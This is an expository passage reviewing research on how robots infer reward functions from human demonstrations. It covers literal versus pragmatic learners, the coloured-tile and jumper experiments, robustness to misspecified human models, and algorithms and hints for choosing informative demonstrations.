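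### Learners that expect to be taught

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues gave the same human paths to three Bayesian learners. The literal learner assumed that the demonstrator was simply doing the task. The pragmatic learner assumed that the demonstrator was showing how to do it, and inferred which reward function would lead a teacher who wanted to influence an observer's beliefs to take the observed path. The third learner made neither assumption and inferred the reward function and the demonstrator's intention together.

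A pragmatic learner can learn more than a literal one from the same step. The earlier example offered a choice between an orange route and an equally long white one, where orange is equally likely to be safe or to lose 2 points. For this choice, the table compares a literal learner with a pragmatic one that assumes the teacher has a belief weight κ of 5. All temperatures are 1.

| The demonstrator takes | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
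|---|---|---|
| The orange route | 81% safe | 98% safe |
| The white route | 64% dangerous | 91% dangerous |

The white route makes the bigger difference because a doer often takes it even if orange is safe, while a teacher who knew orange was safe would usually have stepped on it. The pragmatic learner can therefore learn about danger from a single demonstration that avoids orange, but it will be badly misled if the demonstrator wasn't teaching.

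All three learners assigned a higher probability to the true reward function after Show paths than after Do paths. For the unsure learner, the average difference was 23 percentage points (p < .001). This learner also assigned a probability 9 percentage points higher to the demonstrator trying to inform it after Show paths than after Do paths, so the paths carried some evidence of teaching.

The jumper-tile paths gave the same ordering. Belief in the correct jumper strength was 8 points higher after Show paths for the literal learner, 11 for the pragmatic one and 9 for the unsure one. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the learner knowing that it is being taught. These learners are calculations based on the theory's own assumptions, so the results don't establish whether people would also learn more.

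### What human observers learned

Ho and colleagues showed the 464 tile demonstrations to new participants to find out what people learn from them. They first reported this study in 2018 and later called it Experiment 1b. Each participant watched one animated path, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one.

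Half of the viewers read that their partner knew about the audience and was trying to teach them the colours. The other half were not told this. Two people watched each path under each instruction, for a total of 1,856 viewings. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the path from the effect of believing it was a lesson.

Show paths multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and the instruction multiplied them by about 1.14. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If observers of Do paths were right 70% of the time, their odds would be 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Show paths would raise the odds to 3.5, a probability of about 78%. If observers of Do paths were right 90% of the time, the same effect would raise this only to about 93%.

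The evidence that the instruction helped is weak, with a p-value just below .05. The instruction raised confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as the Show paths did (3.3), but improved accuracy much less. Telling people that a demonstration is meant to teach may make them more confident than the demonstration justifies.

The instruction was also untrue for everyone who read it before watching a Do path. If it works by helping people interpret real teaching, it should help more with Show paths than with Do paths. The estimated interaction is in that direction (0.09 in log-odds), but with a standard error of 0.14 it is too imprecise to be useful.

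Other differences between demonstrations mattered at least as much as whether the demonstrator was doing or showing. The standard deviation across the eight reward functions was 0.92 in log-odds, so a reward function one standard deviation easier than average multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 2.5. Within each group, a demonstrator one standard deviation better than average multiplied the odds by about 1.4, nearly as much as the difference between doing and showing.

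In Experiment 2b of *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues repeated the test with the jumper tiles. They assigned 320 people to the 80 demonstrators, four to each, and gave two of every four the instruction about teaching. Each person watched all 16 of their demonstrator's rounds, with unlimited replays, and judged whether the jumpers in each round were strong or weak.

Show paths helped more here, with a coefficient of 0.90. That implies odds 2.46 times as high, though the paper prints 2.31. The difference matters little in practice, since starting from 70%, the two figures give 85% and 84%. The instruction had no detectable effect, and neither the paths nor the instruction changed people's confidence.

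The table converts the effects in both experiments into percentages, assuming that accuracy would otherwise be 70%. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| | Odds multiplied by | Range | Accuracy, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show path, coloured tiles | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 78% |
| Instruction, coloured tiles | 1.14 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 73% |
| Show path, jumpers | 2.46 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 85% |
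| Instruction, jumpers | 0.99 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 70% |

Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction made no difference with the jumpers because there were only two possible answers instead of eight, and because the gap between Do and Show paths meant that interpretation could have little effect. That is plausible, but the instruction's effect may not have differed between the two experiments. The range for the jumpers includes 1.14, so the results are compatible with the same small benefit in both experiments, or with none.

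### When the context changes the lesson

The instruction may have mattered so little because the tile paths, read literally, already convey most of the lesson. Experiments with infants used actions that are much harder to interpret literally, such as an adult leaning forward to switch on a lamp with her forehead when a hand would work better. In an experiment published in 2002, 69% of 14-month-olds copied the head touch if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The infants also used their hands on the lamp, usually first, so those who copied her had not overlooked the easier method.

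In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely varied whether the adult was communicating. In one version she looked at the infant, called their name and made sure they were paying attention. In the other she did not interact with the infant and began when a colleague signalled that the infant was watching. When she had addressed the infants, they copied the head touch more if her hands were free than if they weren't. The researchers found no such difference when she hadn't addressed them.

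Ho and colleagues explain this with their model of a pragmatic learner. When an adult with free hands turns on a lamp with her head, a literal learner can treat this as a mistake, while a pragmatic learner can also infer that she wants to convey that using the head matters. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head, so the pragmatic learner infers only that the lamp should be on. The model reproduces the pattern in the infants' behaviour, but they built it after the results were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

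They also model a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a magnetic block on some paperclips, either apparently by accident, deliberately, or after saying "Look, watch this". Four-year-olds who had heard those words spent longer exploring similar blocks that weren't magnetic and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. Butler and Markman found no such difference between the accidental and deliberate acts, and three-year-olds didn't show the pattern.

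The infant evidence is disputed. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in a laboratory, at home or at day care. Nearly half copied the head touch after a delay, but whether the adult's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference. The adult in the 2002 study had pretended to be cold, but the adults in this one didn't, so the children had less reason to think the blanket explained why the adult used their head. The laboratory part also had only ten children in the group that saw the adult's hands, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

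Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, propose that the blanket simply distracts infants. When the researchers changed how noticeable the surroundings were, they got the opposite of the usual pattern. This result seriously challenges the idea that infants reason about why the adult used her head. As Király and colleagues point out, distraction doesn't directly explain why addressing the infant should matter. Still, an infant who has just heard their own name may watch more closely, which could increase copying without any reasoning about the adult's intentions.

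### Richer tasks and current machines

The 2016 paper ended by calling for tests with richer features and with learners that take advantage of a teacher's intent. Ho and colleagues' later work included such learners, but the tasks remained simple. Human observers had to distinguish safe from dangerous or strong from weak, and never had to estimate how bad a colour was. The models also predict that a pragmatic learner should sometimes reach the right answer several steps earlier than a literal one. The 2018 paper left this question open, and *Communication in Action* doesn't test it either, because both studies asked people for their judgements only after the demonstration had ended.

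Finer distinctions may be harder to teach by demonstration. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared demonstration with language and found that demonstration was less likely to convey nuanced information, although it was less impaired when teacher and learner perceived things differently. Someone could therefore teach a robot that dark tiles are bad but not whether they are twice or ten times as bad as light ones.

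Many current robots learn to map camera images directly to movements, without inferring a reward function. The choice of demonstration also greatly affects how well these robots learn. In simulations for *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration completed the task, but variation in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Touring the safe colours also varies the path, and comparing Do and Show demonstrations on such a robot would settle whether the tour harms learning.

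Robots that do infer rewards still work with few features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists its small feature set and tabletop tasks among its limitations. Some robots also interpret variation differently from the learners in the tile experiments. Merker and colleagues treat a feature that varies widely across demonstrations as one the teacher may have neglected. If a teacher deliberately varied the arm's distance from a laptop to show that any distance was acceptable, their method could wrongly treat this as neglect.

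Language models might be better suited to recognising a lesson. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models represent what the sender of a text message intends more reliably than they act on it. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) had models act as the teacher, watching a learner move through a network and choosing which connection to reveal. Neither study tested whether a model learns more from a person who is showing how to do a task than from one who is only doing it. Ho and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could give a language model the same 464 tile paths, with and without the instruction about teaching, and compare its answers with those of the human observers.

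## Whether the learner should assume it is being taught

A pragmatic learner can learn more than a literal one from someone who is showing it the task, but someone who is only doing the task can mislead it badly. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person a robot will meet has to ask which assumption does less harm when it is wrong. Milli and Dragan studied this question in their 2019 paper, which also compared the two models on the tile data.

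### Grass and pavement

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. It watches a person who can reach a goal equally well over either. If grass is off limits, the person always takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is only trying to reach the goal takes each route half the time, while someone who is also trying to show the robot what is allowed always takes the grass.

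Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the two rules are equally likely. If the person walks on the grass, both kinds of learner conclude that grass is fine. If the person takes the pavement, a literal learner calculates

P(grass is fine | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic learner assumes the demonstrator is teaching, and a teacher would never take the pavement if grass were fine. After seeing the demonstrator take the pavement, the learner therefore puts the probability that grass is fine at 0, or just above 0 if it allows for mistakes.

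A literal learner is too unsure when it learns from a teacher. Even after the teacher has shown as clearly as she can that grass is off limits, the learner gives a probability of 1/3 to grass being fine. It still considers the correct answer more likely, and after three such demonstrations the probability that grass is fine falls to 1/9. A pragmatic learner is overconfident when it learns from a doer. Half of the doers who may walk on grass take the pavement anyway, and each time the learner wrongly becomes convinced that grass is off limits.

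The damage depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it has to get past another lawn. A shortcut over the grass earns 6 points if walking on grass is fine and loses 6 if it isn't, while the pavement earns nothing. The robot can also ask the person first, which loses 1 point. After seeing someone take the pavement, a literal learner expects to lose 2 points by taking the shortcut and to gain 1 by asking, so it asks. A pragmatic learner takes the pavement without asking.

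| Learner | Person | Points if grass is fine | Points if grass is off limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Showing | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Literal | Showing | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Literal | Doing | 5.5 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Pragmatic | Doing | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The pragmatic learner loses more points by walking around lawns it could have crossed than the literal learner loses by asking questions the teacher has already answered.

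### The case for pragmatic learners

When the person is teaching, a pragmatic learner can be far more useful. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solved a version of the cooperative game in which the human chooses actions with Boltzmann noise. The human weighs each action by how well the pair will do, given what the robot will conclude from it. The robot interprets the actions on the assumption that the human chose them this way. Each player's rule depends on the other's, so the algorithm looks for two rules that are consistent with each other.

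One experiment used a simulated kitchen, where the human wants a particular meal but can't tell the robot which. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on the second turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and never works this out, so the difference here comes entirely from how each robot interprets her actions.

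With four recipes and a fairly careful human, the pragmatic robot and its teacher cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a human who was simply doing the task. With a very error-prone human, the rates fell to 29% and 24% because the human's choices were too random for either robot to learn much from them.

This comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it can't show which change helped. Malik and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing simulated humans with robots that expected a different kind of human. The table shows the share of cooking games that produced the right recipe when the robot expected a human who never makes errors.

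| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, without errors | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% |
| Does, without errors | 74% | 70% |
| Does, with errors | 36% | 38% |

The results depended heavily on whether the human taught and hardly at all on whether the robot expected teaching. The small gaps between the two robots may be due to chance, since each figure averages over random games. In this game, expecting teaching helped a great deal only when the robot also expected the human to make errors. Among robots that did, the pragmatic robot got the recipe right 97% to 100% of the time with a human who taught, while the literal robot did so only 75% of the time.

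### Why one mistake is worse than the other

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of the four pairs in the grass example holds in any task that meets three conditions. H₀ is a doer, H₁ is a teacher, R₀ is a literal robot, R₁ is a pragmatic one, and U(H, R) is the payoff to a pair.

The first condition is that the person and the robot share one payoff, which can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The second is that each robot best-responds to the person it expects, so no other robot would do better with that person. The third is that a teacher, even an imperfect one, does no worse with a literal robot than a doer would.

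1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best possible robot for a teacher.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teacher does no worse than the doer with a literal robot.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best possible robot for a doer.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a doer. Intuitively, a literal robot with the wrong partner gets better demonstrations than it assumes, while a pragmatic robot with the wrong partner gets worse ones and infers too much from them.

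This ranking doesn't yet tell a designer which robot to build, because the proof compares two mismatched pairs, while the designer has to compare two robots that will meet the same people. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 points over the literal one with a teacher and loses 0.75 with a doer, so it is the better choice if more than 60% of people are teaching. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If the robot can't ask, and the shortcut earns 3 points or loses 1, the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 with a teacher and loses only 0.25 with a doer, so it is better if more than a third of people are teaching. The ranking does guarantee that no pair does worse than a pragmatic robot with a doer, which matters most to a designer who wants to avoid the worst case.

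A robot could also weigh both possibilities. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the person is showing, then after seeing the pavement it is 13% sure that grass is fine, compared with 33% for the literal learner and 0% for the pragmatic one. If its estimate of that chance is right and its models of both kinds of person are accurate, it does at least as well on average as either of the others. As with the other robots, the difficulty is that real people may fit neither model.

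### The test on the tile data

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairs on the 464 tile demonstrations, using the model settings from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues. Each learner chose whichever of the eight reward functions it found most probable, and its score was how often that choice was correct.

As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal learner did with the Show group. The literal learner was also slightly more accurate when both learned from the Show group, though that difference wasn't significant. The paper gives the accuracies for real people only in a chart. The literal learner did at least as well as the pragmatic one with both groups, so even a designer who knew that people were trying to teach would have had no reason to prefer the pragmatic learner.

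This contradicts the first step of the proof, so one of the conditions must have failed. When Milli and Dragan had a program generate demonstrations from the teaching model, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. The failure therefore comes from the difference between the teaching model and the people in the Show group.

They proposed that some of these people weren't teaching, or were teaching only part of the time. When they simulated a group in which only 70% followed the teaching model, as in their fits to the Show group, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. They also simulated people who switched between doing and teaching from step to step. The pragmatic learner's accuracy was 97% when everyone had an even mix of the two, but 90% when each simulated person had a mix estimated from a real person. The literal learner's accuracy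 hardly changed in any of these simulations.

The explanation accounts for only part of the loss, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other departures from the model that they couldn't identify.

One possibility is that real teachers leave things out. A pragmatic learner treats a single path that avoids a colour as strong evidence that the colour is dangerous. But a teacher with three safe colours to show might visit only two and think that was enough. The pragmatic learner would then wrongly and confidently conclude that the third colour is dangerous, while the literal learner would remain less certain.

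One possible fix is to have the robot estimate how much each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019) propose something similar in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, where the robot no longer assigns everyone the same strategy. On the tile data, however, Milli and Dragan found that a learner using their better-fitting mixture of doing and teaching was no more accurate about the colours.

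### When better prediction gives worse inference

A model of people achieves a high likelihood by predicting everything they do, including habits unrelated to the reward. A robot inferring a reward function needs only a model of how behaviour changes when the reward changes.

Suppose a designer has recordings of 20 walks, ten by people who were allowed on the grass and ten by people who weren't. People crossed the grass on eight of the first ten walks and two of the second ten. In each group, they kept to the left on nine of the ten walks. Model A captures the habit of keeping left but not the effect of the rule about grass. Model B captures the effect of the rule but gives left and right equal probability. In both models, the two choices are independent.

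| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping left | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of crossing if grass is fine | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of crossing if grass is off limits | 50% | 20% |
| Typical probability given to a walk | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Correct guesses about the rule | 50% | 80% |

Model A makes the full set of recordings 33 times as probable as Model B does, so a designer who went by likelihood would choose Model A. But a robot using Model A learns nothing from watching people, because the model predicts the same behaviour under both rules and the posterior stays at 50% after every walk. Model B identifies the rule correctly in 16 cases out of 20.

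Milli and Dragan's proof uses nine observations and two less lopsided models. The first model makes the observations four times as probable as the second does, but it gives the nine true answers a joint probability of 0.125, while the second gives them 0.148.

Something similar may have happened with the tiles. The teaching model gains likelihood by predicting that people will loop, but once someone has stepped on orange, accurately predicting their next five steps on orange adds little information about purple. A designer could instead choose the model that gives the true reward functions the highest posterior probability. Milli and Dragan point out that this is harder to optimise, because the posterior for each demonstration depends on what the model predicts under every candidate reward function, not only the true one.

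### How far an error in the human model can spread

If a better model of people can make a robot's inferences worse, research on human behaviour may not help robots. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. Their learner uses maximum likelihood. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the average shortfall in the log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions, so a low divergence means good prediction.

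Hong and colleagues' first result applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations. They show how to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, sets whether high or low numbers are better. The constructed person follows the model unless θ is almost 0, in which case a tiny interval around 1 becomes enormously attractive. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. But if the robot sees only the number 1, it concludes that θ is near 1 when θ is really near 0.

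The construction works by altering behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they prove a more hopeful result that excludes it:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Halving the divergence thus halves the limit on the error. The result requires the log-probability of every action, for both the person and the model, to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, and c measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Simple tasks can break this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that the demonstrations determine a single set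 of parameters, which rules out the ambiguity in the traveller's fork example.

This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's because it only sets an upper bound on the error. Better prediction lowers that bound, but the actual error can still rise beneath it. The concavity condition also excludes models like Model A, whose predictions don't depend on the reward.

In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, better models of the person did give better inferences. Some experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated chance. Another used recordings of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and the robot had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that expected near-perfect play could misjudge where the pad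 was. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of human models that were increasingly similar to this program. The robot's error shrank as the models became more similar. But the program was trained on all ten players together, so the test left out the differences between individuals that seem to have hurt the pragmatic learner on the tiles.

A literal learner also depends on a model of the human, which can be wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed learning much more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't foresee a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the larger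 reward can't be much better than the small one. The robustness ranking doesn't help here, because it covers only mistakes about whether the person is doing the task or showing it.

### Letting the person correct the robot

Lazarski and Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by asking a different question, namely whether the person has any way to change a robot's mistaken belief. In their block-building task, the human places her last block before the robot places its own, and she wants either both at the side or one at the side and one on top. Let b be the robot's initial probability that the human wants both at the side. If she places hers at the side, a literal robot that expects a perfect doer raises this probability to

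2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the result is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way they build the structure she didn't want, and she has no other useful move. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and prove that assuming a more rational human can't raise it. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side as a signal that she wants both blocks there, and becomes certain of it. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control whether or not its model of the human is accurate.

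The argument is strong for a person who knows about the signal, but a person who doesn't can send it by accident. If b is 0.2 and goals occur as often as the robot expects, a literal robot always builds the more common structure and is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time with someone who uses the signal, but only 60% of the time with a doer, because half of the doers who want one block in each place start at the side and the robot misreads them. The two robots are equally accurate if half of all people use the signal. If b is 0.1, they are equally accurate if 78% of people use it.

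A signal also works only if both sides give it the same meaning. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. A pair that consistently used the opposite colours would succeed as often as a pair that matched them, though matching seems more natural. In the block-building task, the human and the robot reach the same convention because both start from the same model of a doer, but a real person might not start from that model.

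People can learn a convention, though, which is the best reason to think the tile data understate what pragmatic learners can do. The tile demonstrators never found out what a partner had concluded, so they could not adjust. Someone who works with the same robot every day can notice how it responds and change what they do. This would not help with the literal block-building robot, because every move leads to the same structure.

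In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) also used feedback in training. In their simulation, an artificial teacher showed an artificial learner how to arrange blocks and told it after each demonstration whether it had guessed the goal. Pairing a teacher that avoided ambiguous demonstrations with a pragmatic learner produced faster learning than the standard method, especially when there were few demonstrations. Here, though, "pragmatic" means that the learner practised acting so that it could recognise its own goals from its own movements, not that it reasoned about the teacher's intentions.

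Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which twelve people played the cooking game on a computer, four times with a pragmatic robot and four times with a literal one. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would simply watch. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was only marginally significant (p = .08), but it was significantly more successful with five possible recipes and about equally successful with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

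Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If people teach whether or not a robot expects it, the pragmatic robot's main weakness matters less. But each person played only one five-recipe game with each robot, ten of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the word "student" may have influenced which robot they preferred.

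Larger studies comparing the two kinds of learner with real people as teachers are hard to find. In their 2026 study with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues varied what the robot told its teachers but trained the same kind of maximum-entropy learner on all the demonstrations, so they tested how to get better demonstrations rather than how to interpret them. Milli and Dragan had already proposed helping people teach well instead of building robots that rely on good teaching, and thought that simpler robots might be easier to teach.

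## How good untrained teachers are and whether training helps

Whether people need help to teach depends on how far their demonstrations fall short of the best available. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) presented an algorithm that finds highly informative demonstrations for a learner using IRL, and compared its choices with those of 80 people.

### Ruling out as many weights as possible

Each combination of reward weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A single choice implies an inequality, which with two features divides the space along a straight line. The weights on one side of the line, a half-space, fit the choice, and a learner that assumes perfect choices discards the rest. Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty as the share of weights that still fit after all the demonstrations. They estimate this share by drawing weights at random and counting how many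 fit.

The table uses the traveller whose penalty for a dark tile (d) is twice that for a light one (c). It shows what the learner would learn from different forks if it initially knew only that both penalties were between 0 and 1.

| Roads at the fork | The traveller takes | The learner infers | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 light or 4 dark | Light | d/c is at least 0.5 | 75% |
| 6 light or 4 dark | Light | d/c is at least 1.5 | 33% |
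| 7 light or 4 dark | Light | d/c is at least 1.75 | 29% |
| 9 light or 4 dark | Dark | d/c is at most 2.25 | 78% |
| 12 light or 3 dark | Dark | d/c is at most 4 | 88% |

The most informative forks are those where the two roads are nearly equal for the traveller. The dividing line passes through the weights that would make the roads tie, so a near tie puts the line close to the true weights and few wrong weights remain between them. When one road is obviously better, the line is far from the true weights. The forks with seven and nine light tiles together leave 6% of the weights, while those with six and twelve leave 21%.

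The algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the available starting point whose path removes the most remaining weights. Here it would pick the fork with seven light tiles, then the one with nine. A demonstration never removes more weights later in the sequence than it would have removed earlier, so by a standard theorem the greedy set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would remove. Cakmak and Lopes sketch the proof for a teacher who has only one best path from each starting point. Even with this guarantee, the greedy set could leave 37% of the weights when the best set would leave 1%.

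The advice to look for near-ties also relies on the demonstrator making no mistakes. In a Boltzmann learner's model with a temperature of 1, a person choosing between two roads that differ by 1 point picks the better one only 73% of the time. Seeing the traveller take seven light tiles would therefore make ratios below 1.75 less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two grid maps, with two tasks on each. On one map, a robot had to reach a star over light and dark ground. Both kinds of ground carried the same penalty in Task 1, and dark ground carried ten times the penalty of light ground in Task 2. On the other map, the robot could finish at either a star or a diamond. Both earned the same reward in Task 3, and the diamond earned twice the reward of the star in Task 4.

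For Tasks 1 and 2, the algorithm selected a single demonstration that started where two ways to the star were nearly equally good. Task 3 needed more than one, because a robot that goes to the star might just be avoiding the diamond. When the demonstrations started in random places, a simulated learner needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two. The random demonstrations also followed the best route, so the algorithm's advantage came entirely from choosing where the demonstrations started.

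### Smaller sets and more maps

The share of weights left is an imperfect measure of how well a learner will behave. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the teacher shows two equally good actions from the same state, and the learner infers that they tie exactly. With two features, the weights that produce an exact tie form a line. A line has no area, so the measured uncertainty falls to zero and the algorithm stops, even though many different reward functions may lie on that line.

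Brown and Niekum instead look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can work out how to act everywhere on the map. Their algorithm lists the inequalities that make the teacher's behaviour optimal in every state and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. They compared the methods on 20 random grids with eight features, using one-step demonstrations. The older method stopped after an average of 5 to 8 steps, depending on how many random weights it drew, and the learner chose wrongly in 19% to 31% of states. The new method used 17 steps, and the learner chose wrongly in 0.7% of states.

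Even a perfect set of demonstrations on one map may not prepare a learner for another. If a map has no dark tiles, no demonstration on it can teach the penalty for crossing one. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave uncertainty about the reward function that only a different environment can resolve. Their algorithm therefore picks environments first, then the feedback to give in each. In simulations with two kinds of grid, learners taught this way lost almost no reward on maps they had never seen, while those given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback lost more.

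Larian and colleagues also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of paths did better, because a teacher can compare any two paths, including two bad ones or two that start in different places.

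All these algorithms are given the true reward weights and assume a particular kind of learner. They can't replace human teachers, who are asked for demonstrations because they know the reward, but they provide a standard for judging how well people teach.

### Eighty teachers, with and without a hint

Cakmak and Lopes recruited their 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to teach a robot to find its way around a foreign planet. Each person taught one of the four tasks, and the researchers offered $4 to whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples. When a participant clicked on a square, the computer drew the best route from it, which the participant could then submit as a demonstration. Because the computer drew the routes, the study tested only whether people could choose good situations to demonstrate.

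Half of the participants read only "Try to choose the most informative paths for the robot." The other half read a short hint, the same for every task, that informative paths let the robot see all types of terrain and show it which way to go when there are several viable routes. They also read that a path is less informative if the alternatives are obviously bad.

Five of 40 people taught optimally without the hint, compared with 17 of 40 who received it. A gap that large would be unlikely if the hint made no difference (p ≈ .005, exact test). The table gives the results by task, with ten people in each group.

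| Task | Optimal teachers, no hint | Optimal teachers, hint | Weights left, no hint | Weights left, hint | Weights left, algorithm | p for weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: equal ground | 3 | 4 | 34% | 31% | 16% | .69 |
| 2: costly dark ground | 0 | 4 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below .05 |
| 3: equal goals | 2 | 6 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | .07 |
| 4: unequal goals | 0 | 3 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | .06 |

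The hint reduced the average uncertainty in every task, but only the reduction in Task 2 was statistically significant. (The reduction in Task 3 is described as significant in the paper's text, but the table lists p = .07 for that task.) The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed real effects in Tasks 3 and 4. The two tasks with unequal costs or values were the hardest to teach without help, and nobody taught either optimally.

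In Task 2, the hint seems to have helped some people completely and others hardly at all. Four of the ten people who read it chose the optimal path, which leaves almost no uncertainty. The group's average was 30%, so the other six must have left about 50% of the weights on average, nearly as much as people without the hint. But three of the six chose paths through the junction where the robot has to decide between a long light road and a short dark one. Cakmak and Lopes describe these paths as relatively informative, so the measure may undervalue them.

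Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, but a long path helps only if the robot passes real alternatives, and many of its steps may be the obvious choice under almost any weights. Others started very close to the goal, where there was little left to decide. In Task 4, some tried to include obstacles, and in Tasks 3 and 4 some gave too few demonstrations. The few who succeeded without a hint seem to have understood the principle, and one wrote that they had tried "to involve as many crossroads as possible".

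### Why sensible teachers can still be far from optimal

In the tile task, people who were showing emphasised safe colours much as Ho and colleagues' model predicted. This is compatible with the poor results on the foreign planet because the two studies used different standards. Ho and colleagues compared people who were showing with people who were doing, so a modest change in the right direction counted as success. Cakmak and Lopes compared people with an algorithm that calculated exactly what each path would rule out.

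The tasks also required different kinds of reasoning. On the coloured tiles, people could show that orange was safe by stepping on it. On the planet, they had to find a place where two routes were nearly equal, which meant evaluating a route that the robot would not take. Although neither study tested this directly, people may be good at judging what can be inferred from an action but much worse at finding the situation in which it would be most informative.

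The shortfall in untrained teaching is a problem for pragmatic learners, which assume that the teacher chose demonstrations to be informative. Brown and Niekum's pragmatic learner learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did in a simulated ball-sorting task, but their algorithm had selected those demonstrations. A person who picks the longest path because it looks thorough could mislead such a learner.

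### Training people to demonstrate

Matthew Howard's group at King's College London has tried training that is more intensive than a hint, which takes less than a minute to read. Novices practise and see how their teaching differs from the ideal. Aoyama and Howard (2021) reported in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* that guidance and training reduced the error in a simple robot's learned skill by up to 66.5%.

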